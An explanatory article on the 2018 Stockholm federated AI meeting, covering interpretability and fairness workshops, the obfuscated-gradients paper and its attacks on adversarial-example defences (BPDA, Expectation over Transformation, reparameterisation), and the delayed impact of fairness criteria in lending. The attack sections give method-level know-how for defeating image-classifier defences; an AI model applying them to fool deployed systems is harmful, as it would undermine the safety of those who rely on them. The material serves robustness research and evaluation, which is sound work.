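# ICML 2018 and the Stockholm Federated AI Meeting: adversarial robustness, fairness and the autonomous weapons pledge

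## The July 2018 meeting and its workshops on interpretability and fairness

The Federated AI Meeting (FAIM) brought together five artificial intelligence conferences in Stockholm from 10 to 19 July 2018. The three large ones were the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), which covers software and robots that act for themselves, often in groups. IJCAI also served as that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, so it was called IJCAI-ECAI. IJCAI's call for workshop proposals also listed two smaller conferences, on case-based reasoning and on combinatorial search. ICML and AAMAS ran from 10 to 15 July, and IJCAI-ECAI continued until FAIM closed on the 19th.

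### What the conferences shared

The member conferences kept their own reviewing and awards but shared part of their audience. Under the rules in ICML's *FAIM Federated Ticket Information*, a ticket to ICML's main conference also covered AAMAS's main conference and the Friday workshops, and a workshop ticket covered every joint workshop on Saturday and Sunday. The rules did not list IJCAI's main conference among the events covered. On the afternoon of Friday 13 July, the three large conferences held a joint plenary session with Joyce Chai of Michigan State University and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as speakers.

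The workshops were the most fully federated part of the meeting, with a single programme of 67 held from 13 to 15 July. IJCAI had told applicants that it would favour proposals from organisers who normally met at different conferences, and that it might merge overlapping proposals. In their *Chairs' Welcome* (2018), the AAMAS chairs called the meeting "inaugural" and thanked the organisers for doing much more work than usual.

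ICML 2018 received 2,473 submissions and accepted 621, both records for the conference. AAMAS accepted 190 of 743 full papers, so both conferences accepted about a quarter. ICML gave its two best paper awards to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt. The runners-up were papers on games between learning systems, matrix approximation and fairness without demographic data. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston won the test of time award for a 2008 paper on language processing with neural networks.

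The awards are a poor guide to which topics were most prominent at the conference. Abel (2018), in *ICML 2018 Notes*, wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had the biggest room and apparently the most papers, and that some people jokingly renamed the conference "ICRL".

### The basic terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. Its makers train it on examples with known answers until it makes few errors on them. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Anyone who can compute it knows which way to adjust each pixel of a photograph, and a change too faint for a person to notice may be enough to make the model label a cat as a dog. An adversarial example is an input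 changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won their award for breaking most of the recent defences against such inputs.

A fairness criterion requires some statistic of a model's decisions to be equal across groups. Under the simplest criterion, demographic parity, a bank that approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group must approve 60 per cent of those from the other. Liu and colleagues showed that such a constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect.

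Interpretability is the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable to people. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and kills a person without a human making the final decision. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, announced a pledge against such weapons at IJCAI on 18 July.

### The workshop on interpretability

IJCAI's *Workshops* lists interpretability and fairness together in a single entry for a "federation" of four workshops that lasted all three days. Two dealt with explanation in AI and in deep learning. The other two were the third Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) and the fifth Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML).

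The interest had partly legal and political causes. *機械学習の公平性と解釈可能性* ("Fairness and interpretability in machine learning"; Ohori, 2018), slides for a reading group on 28 July, two weeks after the workshops, began with two recent events: the charge that a system for predicting reoffending was unfair, and a new right for people to demand a meaningful explanation of decisions based on their data.

WHI met on Saturday 14 July. Been Kim, Kush Varshney and Adrian Weller edited its papers as the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018). The series brought together people who build models simple enough to read and people who try to explain, after the fact, "black-box" models whose workings are too complex to follow. In the 2017 announcement, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organisers also asked how to quantify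 interpretability or set down axioms for it. The 2018 programme, listed on the workshop's page *Location and Registration*, had seventeen short contributed talks, three invited talks and a closing panel.

The first talk of the morning was on *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), in which Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argued that nobody can call a system interpretable without saying who has to interpret it. They distinguished six roles, which they summarised a few months later in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018). Creators build the system, operators work with it directly, executors make decisions based on its outputs, and decision subjects are affected by those decisions. Data subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners are auditors or ombudsmen.

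Ohori's slides apply the scheme to a bank loan and list two demands for each role, explainability and transparency. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for an output, and transparency is openness about the system's workings and its training data.

| Role | In a loan decision | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Firm that develops the system | Important | Important |
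| Operator | Bank employee who runs it | Important | Sometimes important |
| Executor | Bank employee who grants or refuses the loan | Important | Not important |
| Decision subject | Applicant | Important | Sometimes important |
| Data subject | Past applicants | Not important | Important |
| Examiner | Financial regulator | Important | Important |

The rows for the executor and the data subject are exact opposites, so a single explanation screen will not serve both. The employee who approves the loan needs a reason for this output but not the source code. A past applicant has no decision at stake but has an interest in knowing what the bank did with their old file.

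Later researchers found the roles too coarse. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such schemes conflate what people know with what they need. Creators are usually the experts, so designers give them the tools that show individual features and cases, but an auditor with far less technical knowledge might want the same detail. It also criticises role-based schemes for presenting roles as fairly static, even when their inventors grant that one person can hold several. These are good reasons to subdivide the scheme, but they don't undermine its premise that interpretability is relative to a person.

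In another WHI paper, Dennis Collaris, Leo Vink and Jarke van Wijk described dashboards they had built to explain a fraud-detection model's outputs to experts at the insurer Achmea. By Ohori's account, the experts particularly liked rule-based explanations and found one of the standard plots too simple. Different techniques also produced conflicting explanations of the same case, but this did not affect the experts' assessment. This is only one case study, but it suggests that users may not notice when an explanation is unreliable, so someone has to check its reliability in another way.

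### Measuring whether explanations are stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed such a check in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, which they presented at WHI that afternoon. Their premise was that similar inputs should get similar explanations. If two loan applicants differ by a few euros of income and the model treats them alike, it would be odd for one explanation to cite income and the other postcode.

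One of the methods they examined, LIME, shows how this can happen. To explain a single decision, LIME generates many artificial inputs around the real one and records the probability that the classifier gives for each. It then approximates the model locally by fitting a simple linear formula to these results, giving more weight to the inputs closest to the original. LIME presents the features with the largest coefficients as the ones that mattered. If the original input changes slightly, LIME generates a different set of artificial inputs, which may produce a different formula.

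Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured this with a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. Write f(x) for the explanation of input x, as a list of feature weights. The measure is

L(x) = the maximum, over all inputs x′ close to x, of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the double bars stand for distance. Suppose two applicants lie 0.1 apart on some common scale. If their explanations lie 0.05 apart, the ratio is 0.5; if the explanations lie 2 apart, it is 20. L(x) is the worst ratio anywhere in the neighbourhood, so lower is better. The restriction to a neighbourhood matters because nobody expects the same explanation for very different inputs.

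This resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the researcher looks for the small change that most distorts the explanation instead of the label. Most explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, so the researcher cannot follow a gradient, as is usual, and has to search by informed trial and error. For discrete inputs, where tiny changes make no sense, the two researchers used a variant that compares real data points with their neighbours.

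They ran the test on 100 points from each of several standard public datasets and concluded that most current methods fell short, although the measure has no pass mark. According to Ohori's summary of the results, LIME was less robust than the other methods. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) repeats the original paper's caution that an acceptable value depends on the application and that the number is useful mainly for comparing methods.

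There is a further difficulty. A high ratio can come from a jumpy explanation method or from a jumpy model, and the score does not separate the two. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) contains a proof that helps to pull them apart. It covers SmoothGrad, which averages the slope of the model's output over many noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME. For both methods the ratio can never exceed

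L = G / 2σ

where G is the steepest slope of the model and σ is the spread of the noise. G is a property of the model and σ is a setting of the explanation method. Doubling the noise halves the bound, at the cost that the explanation then describes a wider region and says less about the individual case. The number of features does not enter the bound at all, which is good news for images and other large inputs.

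In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) studied how the model itself affects the stability of its explanations. They measured how likely a model is to be smooth around a given input, rather than how it behaves in the worst case, and showed in theory and on simulated and real data that smoother models tend to allow more stable explanations. A developer who wants stable explanations may therefore do better to change the model than to switch to another explanation tool.

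*ExSum* (2022) challenges the premise itself with the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test in this tree looks at the second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may test quite different features. A correct explanation therefore has to differ sharply between the two inputs, and a smooth one would be false.

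That seems right, and a method that returned the same weights for every input would also score zero, the best possible score, while explaining nothing. *ExSum* still treats stability as useful, on the ground that people find it harder to extract a general pattern from a model that behaves erratically. The measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is therefore best used to show developers where explanations change abruptly. They then need a separate check on correctness to determine whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

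### The workshop on fairness

FAT/ML was the older series. Hardt, one of the winners of the 2018 best paper award, had organised the 2014 edition with Solon Barocas (NIPS, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*). By February 2018 the series had led to a separate conference in New York, FAT* (2018), which expected more than 450 people. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova (2018) reported on a meeting of about fifty experts that March and wrote that the field had grown from a small number of papers into a major subfield, while what fairness should mean was still an open question.

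The Stockholm workshop took place on Sunday 15 July, with two invited talks, eight contributed talks and twenty posters by Ohori's count. The FAT/ML call for papers had given the dates as 14 and 15 July, but WHI had the federation's room on the Saturday. In the call, the organisers asked which formal fairness criteria are meaningful, how they trade off against one another and whether the law could accept them. They also asked how to test an algorithm for discrimination without seeing its code, who should decide what is fair once machines optimise for fairness, and whether there are dangers in treating fairness as a computational problem at all.

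The organisers emphasised two topics, causal inference and biased data. Causal inference tries to predict what would happen if somebody intervened, rather than identify what tends to occur together in past data. The workshop made its most practical contribution on biased data.

The research institute AI Now lists *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) in the workshop's proceedings. The paper starts from a practice in the electronics industry, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no equivalent. A developer could download a collection of photographs and train a face recognition system on it without learning who was in the pictures or how they had been obtained.

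The datasheet they propose is a set of written answers from the people who made a dataset. It explains why they created the dataset, what it contains, when, where and how they gathered the data, and which uses they recommend. If the data concern people, the datasheet also covers those people's demographics and whether they consented. The researchers wrote two prototypes, one for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of face photographs, and one for a set of texts that researchers use to train programs to tell favourable opinions from unfavourable ones.

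In the journal version of the paper, published at the end of 2021, Gebru and colleagues say explicitly that a datasheet serves both the users and the creators of a dataset. Users need the answers to decide whether the dataset suits their purpose. Creators benefit mainly from writing the answers, which makes them think about their assumptions and about possible harms before release. A datasheet does not remove bias, and a creator can still fill it in carelessly, but it gives an examiner, in the sense of Tomsett and colleagues, written answers to hold the creator to.

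The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include datasheets, where relevant, in their technical documentation, covering where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled them.

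## How seven defences against adversarial examples failed

Researchers first reported adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, and by 2018 they were publishing many defences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which met a few months before the Stockholm gathering, accepted thirteen papers on the subject. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them. All nine defences were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven disabled the usual way of finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

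### How an attacker uses the gradient

In these tests the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network and the defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome. The attacker is mainly restricted in how much the image can be changed. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each colour value can usually change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

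The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps within that limit:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

L is the network's error on image x when the correct label is y. The gradient, ∇L, has one number for each colour value, and the sign of that number determines whether the attack raises or lowers the value slightly. The step size is α, and Proj moves any value outside the limit back to the limit. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an undefended network classifies 94.78 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but scores zero under attacks of this sort.

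If a defence makes the gradient useless, the network still misclassifies images within the limit, but the attacker no longer knows how to change a photograph to find them. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so blind trial and error works poorly. The attack fails, and the defence's reported accuracy is high.

Researchers already called this gradient masking and knew it was an incomplete defence. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, intentionally or not. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adopts their definition and their division into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

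### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no usable slope. One such defence is thermometer encoding, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues. Many researchers blamed adversarial examples on networks responding almost linearly to their inputs, and Buckman and colleagues wanted to break that linearity. They replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, the k-th digit is 1 if the value is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

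If a pixel's value rises from 0.66 to 0.69, the code stays the same. Once the value passes 0.7, the seventh digit jumps to 1. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker cannot use it to tell whether to make the pixel lighter or darker.

The answer to this is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get an answer, and the backward pass works back from the error to the pixels, combining the slopes of all the layers on the way. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone, so the attack always faces the real defence. On the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that resembles it. For digit k of the thermometer code, the replacement is

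min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a value of 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounded up to whole numbers, these are the digits of the true code. Unlike the true code, they change when the value changes slightly. At 0.67, each of the first six is 0.01 higher. The resulting gradient is approximate, but accurate enough to lead to an adversarial example over many steps.

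Many defences instead clean up the image before the network classifies it, and the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original. On the backward pass, the attacker can therefore treat the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. When Athalye and colleagues did the same on the forward pass too, the attack was many times weaker or failed altogether.

Buckman and colleagues had tested thermometer encoding with an attack of their own, which left 50 per cent accuracy. BPDA left none.

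### Random choices and long computations

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices. Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each image at random, from 299 pixels wide to at most 330, and then added a random border to bring it to 331. A gradient computed for one resizing is of little use against the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation, is to average the gradient over many random draws:

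∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

where f is the classifier and each tᵢ is one random draw of the transformation. The attacker then moves in a direction that works on average, whatever the defence happens to choose. Xie and colleagues had considered such an attack over a large range of random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out. They reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

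One method from Chuan Guo and colleagues randomly removes parts of the image and fills them in again. Another rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. Both methods are random and have no usable gradient, so the attack on them combined averaging with BPDA.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of every round. If each slope is 0.5, less than a trillionth of the signal is left after fifty rounds, and if each is well above 1, the product becomes too large to use.

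Two of the defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, had this problem. Both use a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to replace the input with a similar but more natural image before classification. In Defense-GAN, a generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image. The defence searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z).

Reparameterisation avoids that search by having the attacker look for a suitable z directly instead of changing pixels. The generator can already produce any image G(z), so a perfect version of the defence would leave it unchanged, and the attacker has to compute slopes through the generator only once. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example of this kind every time. On average they had to change the image 1.46 times as much as for an undefended network.

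The real Defense-GAN, however, has an imperfect search that often ends at a slightly different image, and this was enough to make the reparameterisation attack fail. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45 per cent of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, so reparameterisation alone did not defeat any working defence in the study. It did undermine the reasoning behind Defense-GAN, because the defence owed its remaining strength to errors in its own search.

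### What was left of the defences

The table compares the accuracy of five of the defences under their authors' own attacks with their accuracy under the new ones. The rows are not comparable with one another because ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder than CIFAR-10, while MNIST is much easier.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the authors' own attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
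|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Input randomisation (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | about 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |

Another of the seven, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), switches off parts of the network at random. Athalye and colleagues reported that they had reduced its accuracy to zero. The last was local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure that Xingjun Ma and colleagues had used to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones. Ma and colleagues said that they did not intend this detector as a defence. It was the easiest of the seven to beat. When attackers ignored it and looked for images that the network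 misclassified with high confidence, the detector let through 97 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent of unmodified images.

### Why adversarial training survived

The two remaining papers both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting images. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the network's weights θ solve

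min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the permitted limit, that causes the greatest error. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise that error. In practice, projected gradient descent finds δ.

This method does not interfere with the gradient, so the new techniques were not needed. Ordinary attacks found adversarial examples for about half of the images, as Madry and colleagues had said they would, and accuracy fell to 47 per cent at the usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images. The defence survived in the sense that their claim was true, but an attacker could still often fool the network.

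The claims in the other paper, by Taesik Na and colleagues, held up because they were modest. The paper's network kept about 15 per cent accuracy at half the usual limit, while the method of Madry and colleagues kept over 70 per cent at the same limit.

The second row of the table shows that thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Buckman and colleagues had trained the network on examples from their own, weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

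Athalye and colleagues note that the method was difficult to apply to image collections as large as ImageNet, and that a network trained against one type of change, such as a small shift in every pixel, gains only limited protection against others.

### Warning signs and advice

An attacker with more information, more steps or more room to change the image should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues used this principle to list five signs that a defence is obfuscating its gradients:

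- Attacks that take a single step work better than attacks that take many.
- Attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with it.
- Some images resist attack even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- A much larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

Some of these signs were visible in the original papers. Buckman and colleagues reported 80 per cent accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67 per cent on adversarial examples made for a different model. An attack with no limit on how much it could change the image fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5 per cent of the time, even though it could have replaced the image altogether.

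Passing all five tests does not prove that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

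The 2018 paper also gives advice on testing a defence. Researchers who propose a defence should define a realistic threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may do. At a minimum, the attacker should know the network's structure and training method and be able to submit inputs to it. Limits on computing time do not count as security, so a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

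Claims should be specific enough to test, such as "90 per cent accuracy when no colour value moves by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access". Releasing the code and the trained model also helps. Complete code had been released for only four of the nine papers.

Above all, researchers should try an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. They should also record the best attack for each image, not the best attack overall. Suppose one attack fools the network on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half. Each alone leaves 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them reduces it to zero. In the slides for their Stockholm talk, Athalye and colleagues wrote that the purpose of an evaluation is to try and fail to show that the defence is wrong.

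### Limits of the study and a correction

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the broken defences fail than that the two surviving ones work. They attacked several defences one component at a time, and usually did not test them in combination with adversarial training. In their slides they justified this by saying that weak defences rarely combine into a strong one. They added that they had shown their results to the researchers who proposed the defences, but might still have made mistakes.

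The 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) was tested on a flawed reconstruction of the defence. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), by Carlini and SAP's lead author, Guneet Dhillon, reported that the flaw had weakened the defence and that the original attack was not effective against a correct version. The conclusion that SAP was ineffective was still right, because a new use of BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

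### Adaptive attacks after 2018

Researchers quickly took up the advice to test defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from major conferences, most of which had come with adaptive tests. The teams behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

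This time the attacks required no new techniques. Many authors had tested their defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, but had not adapted those attacks to their own defences. Some repeated the mistake of 2018 more directly. One defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately masked the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own.

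That makes it difficult to compare hundreds of defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this by restricting which defences can enter its leaderboard. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation loop before answering. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The organisers test every remaining network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients. They also accept results from adaptive attacks by other researchers and list the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against each network.

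*MeanSparse* (2024) shows why the outside results are necessary. The method is added to an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations around the average value inside it, which creates a region where the gradient is zero. On RobustBench, the best network with this addition scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, apparently a record. BPDA reduces the score to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the 73.71 per cent of the same network without MeanSparse.

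By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences. In 2025 researchers found that tests of defences for language models were again too weak.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

The best established result on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit is 73.71 per cent, from a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The network of Madry and colleagues now scores 44.04 per cent. The gain of almost 30 points in six years came mainly from larger networks, more data and improvements to adversarial training, the method that had survived in 2018.

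The leading network trained on 300 million artificial images, and the attacks it faced during training made each step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also classify unaltered photographs less accurately. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared them with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at this limit.

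Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more computing power will close the gap. They estimate that robust accuracy would level off at around 90 per cent, and that reaching that point would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. In a small test, people also scored only about 90 per cent on images altered to fool the leading network. On the rest, the alteration had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that is right, part of the remaining gap comes from test images whose labels are wrong, and 100 per cent is not a realistic target.

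Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples more to the networks themselves. They studied the set of images that an undefended network confidently labels "cat", most of which look like noise to a person. These images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of cats vary in about 20, so almost any picture is close to one that the network would label a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, which fits the explanation but does not prove that set size is the cause. Even the most robust networks' sets still had far more than 20 dimensions.

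## When fairness constraints harm the group they protect

ICML's other best paper, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), tested a different kind of safeguard, fairness criteria meant to protect disadvantaged groups. Researchers had mostly judged these criteria on a snapshot of the population. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied how decisions made under the criteria later affect the protected group. They found that two common criteria can leave the group worse off, even in cases where a bank interested only in profit would have left it better off.

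### Lending in one step

In Liu and colleagues' model, a bank sees each applicant's credit score and decides whether to lend. A higher score means a higher probability p of repayment. They assume the score captures everything relevant to repayment, so two people with the same score have the same p whatever their group. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, while refused applicants' scores stay the same. The model covers only one round of lending. It also fits other decisions, such as college admission, where the score measures preparation and success means graduating.

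Take an invented example in which repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150. The expected change in a borrower's score is

Δ(p) = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

so a loan helps on average only if p is above 2/3. The bank gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults. Its expected profit is

u(p) = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

and it breaks even at p = 0.8. The population consists of a disadvantaged group A and a better-off group B.

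| Probability of repayment | Share of A | Share of B | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 80% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | −60 | −2 |

Loans to the people in the middle row are good for the borrowers and bad for the bank. The change in a group's mean score is the expected score change at each level of p, multiplied by the share of the group that gets loans at that level, and summed over all levels.

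Liu and colleagues compare three policies. Under the profit-maximising policy, the bank lends to everyone above its break-even point. In the example, it lends to 20 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B, and A's mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points.

Under demographic parity, the bank has to lend to the same share of each group, and it chooses the share that earns it the most. Under equal opportunity, it has to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay, which is called the true positive rate. In group A, 59 per cent would repay, but when the bank maximises profit, only 18 per cent of the group both get a loan and repay it, so the rate is 18/59, or about 31 per cent. In group B, the rate is 72/80, or 90 per cent. To satisfy either criterion, the bank generally needs a different score threshold for each group, and using different thresholds may face legal challenges.

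### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank lends to the best applicants in A first and works its way down. Liu and colleagues plot the change in the group's mean score against the share of the group with loans, and call the result the outcome curve. In the example, it climbs to +10.5 at 20 per cent and to a peak of +12.75 at 50 per cent. Beyond that point, the bank is lending to people who will probably default, and the curve falls. It crosses zero at about 71 per cent.

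A policy causes active harm if it lowers the group's mean score. It causes relative harm if it leaves the group worse off than a profit-maximising policy would, even if the mean score rises. For group A, relative harm starts when the bank lends to more than about 54 per cent of the group, and active harm starts at 71 per cent. Lending to fewer than 20 per cent also causes relative harm, because it denies loans to people who would benefit.

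### When each policy helps or harms

A bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm if every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. This holds in the example, since the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8 and the borrower when it is 2/3. The condition is plausible for ordinary lending, where the bank loses the money it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only the interest if the borrower repays. It would fail for a lender whose fees and interest were high enough to make money from people who often default.

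The effect of demographic parity depends on the size of group A. If A makes up 30 of every 100 applicants, the bank earns 16 units by lending to half of each group, but only 8.5 by lending to 80 per cent of each, because it loses so much on bad loans in A. It therefore lends to half of each group, and A's mean score rises by 12.75, more than it would if the bank maximised profit without the parity constraint.

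If A makes up only 10 of the 100, the same two choices earn the bank 22 and 29.5 units. The bank now earns more by accepting bad loans in the small group so that it can keep lending to 80 per cent of the large one. A's mean score falls by 5.25 points.

Equal opportunity can go wrong in the same way, but not always at the same point:

| A's share of the population | Demographic parity: share of A with loans | Change in A's mean score | Equal opportunity: share of A with loans | Change in A's mean score |
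|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 15% | 80% | −5.25 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 10% | 80% | −5.25 | 85% | −8.4 |

Liu and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Demographic parity causes active harm if A is small enough and if lending to A at the profit-maximizing rate for B would lower A's mean score. Equal opportunity has a similar condition. They also found cases in which demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms, so neither criterion is always better for the protected group.

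Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend too little. Suppose 40 per cent of A have p = 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, while half of B have 0.9 and half have 0.7. To maximise profit, the bank lends to 40 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. These loans go to about 86 per cent of the people in A who would repay, but only 56 per cent of those in B, where many of them fall just below the threshold. If A is the smaller group, the most profitable way to equalise the two rates is to cut lending in A to about 26 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never gives that group fewer loans than profit maximisation does.

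### A test on real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran a simulation on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the data showed how often black and white people with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers assumed that a borrower's score would rise by 75 points after repayment and fall by 150 after default. They set the black share of the population at 18 per cent and, as in the data, let repayment rates at the same score differ between the groups.

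Demographic parity caused active harm to black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity caused no active harm at either ratio, and at four to one it changed black borrowers' mean score by about as much as maximizing profit did.

A bank with a ratio of ten lends only to people with at least a 91 per cent chance of repaying. It turns away many people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness criterion has more room to help. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the effects of the loans are assumed. The simulation therefore shows that the harm is possible with realistic groups, not that any bank has caused it.

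### Underestimated scores and a direct alternative

The case for fairness criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. Suppose the bank estimates p = 0.7 for half of the people in A whose true p is 0.9. A bank that maximizes profit then lends to only 10 per cent of A, and the gain in the group's mean score drops from 10.5 to 5.25. If A makes up 30 per cent of the population, demographic parity still raises the mean by 12.75, so its advantage over maximum profit grows from 2.25 points to 7.5.

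Liu and colleagues showed that systematic underestimation lowers lending to the group under maximum profit and demographic parity, and under equal opportunity if one further condition holds. Underestimation widens the range of cases in which a fairness criterion does better than maximum profit, but it does not rule out harm. In the example, demographic parity still lowers A's mean score by 5.25 if A is 10 per cent of the population.

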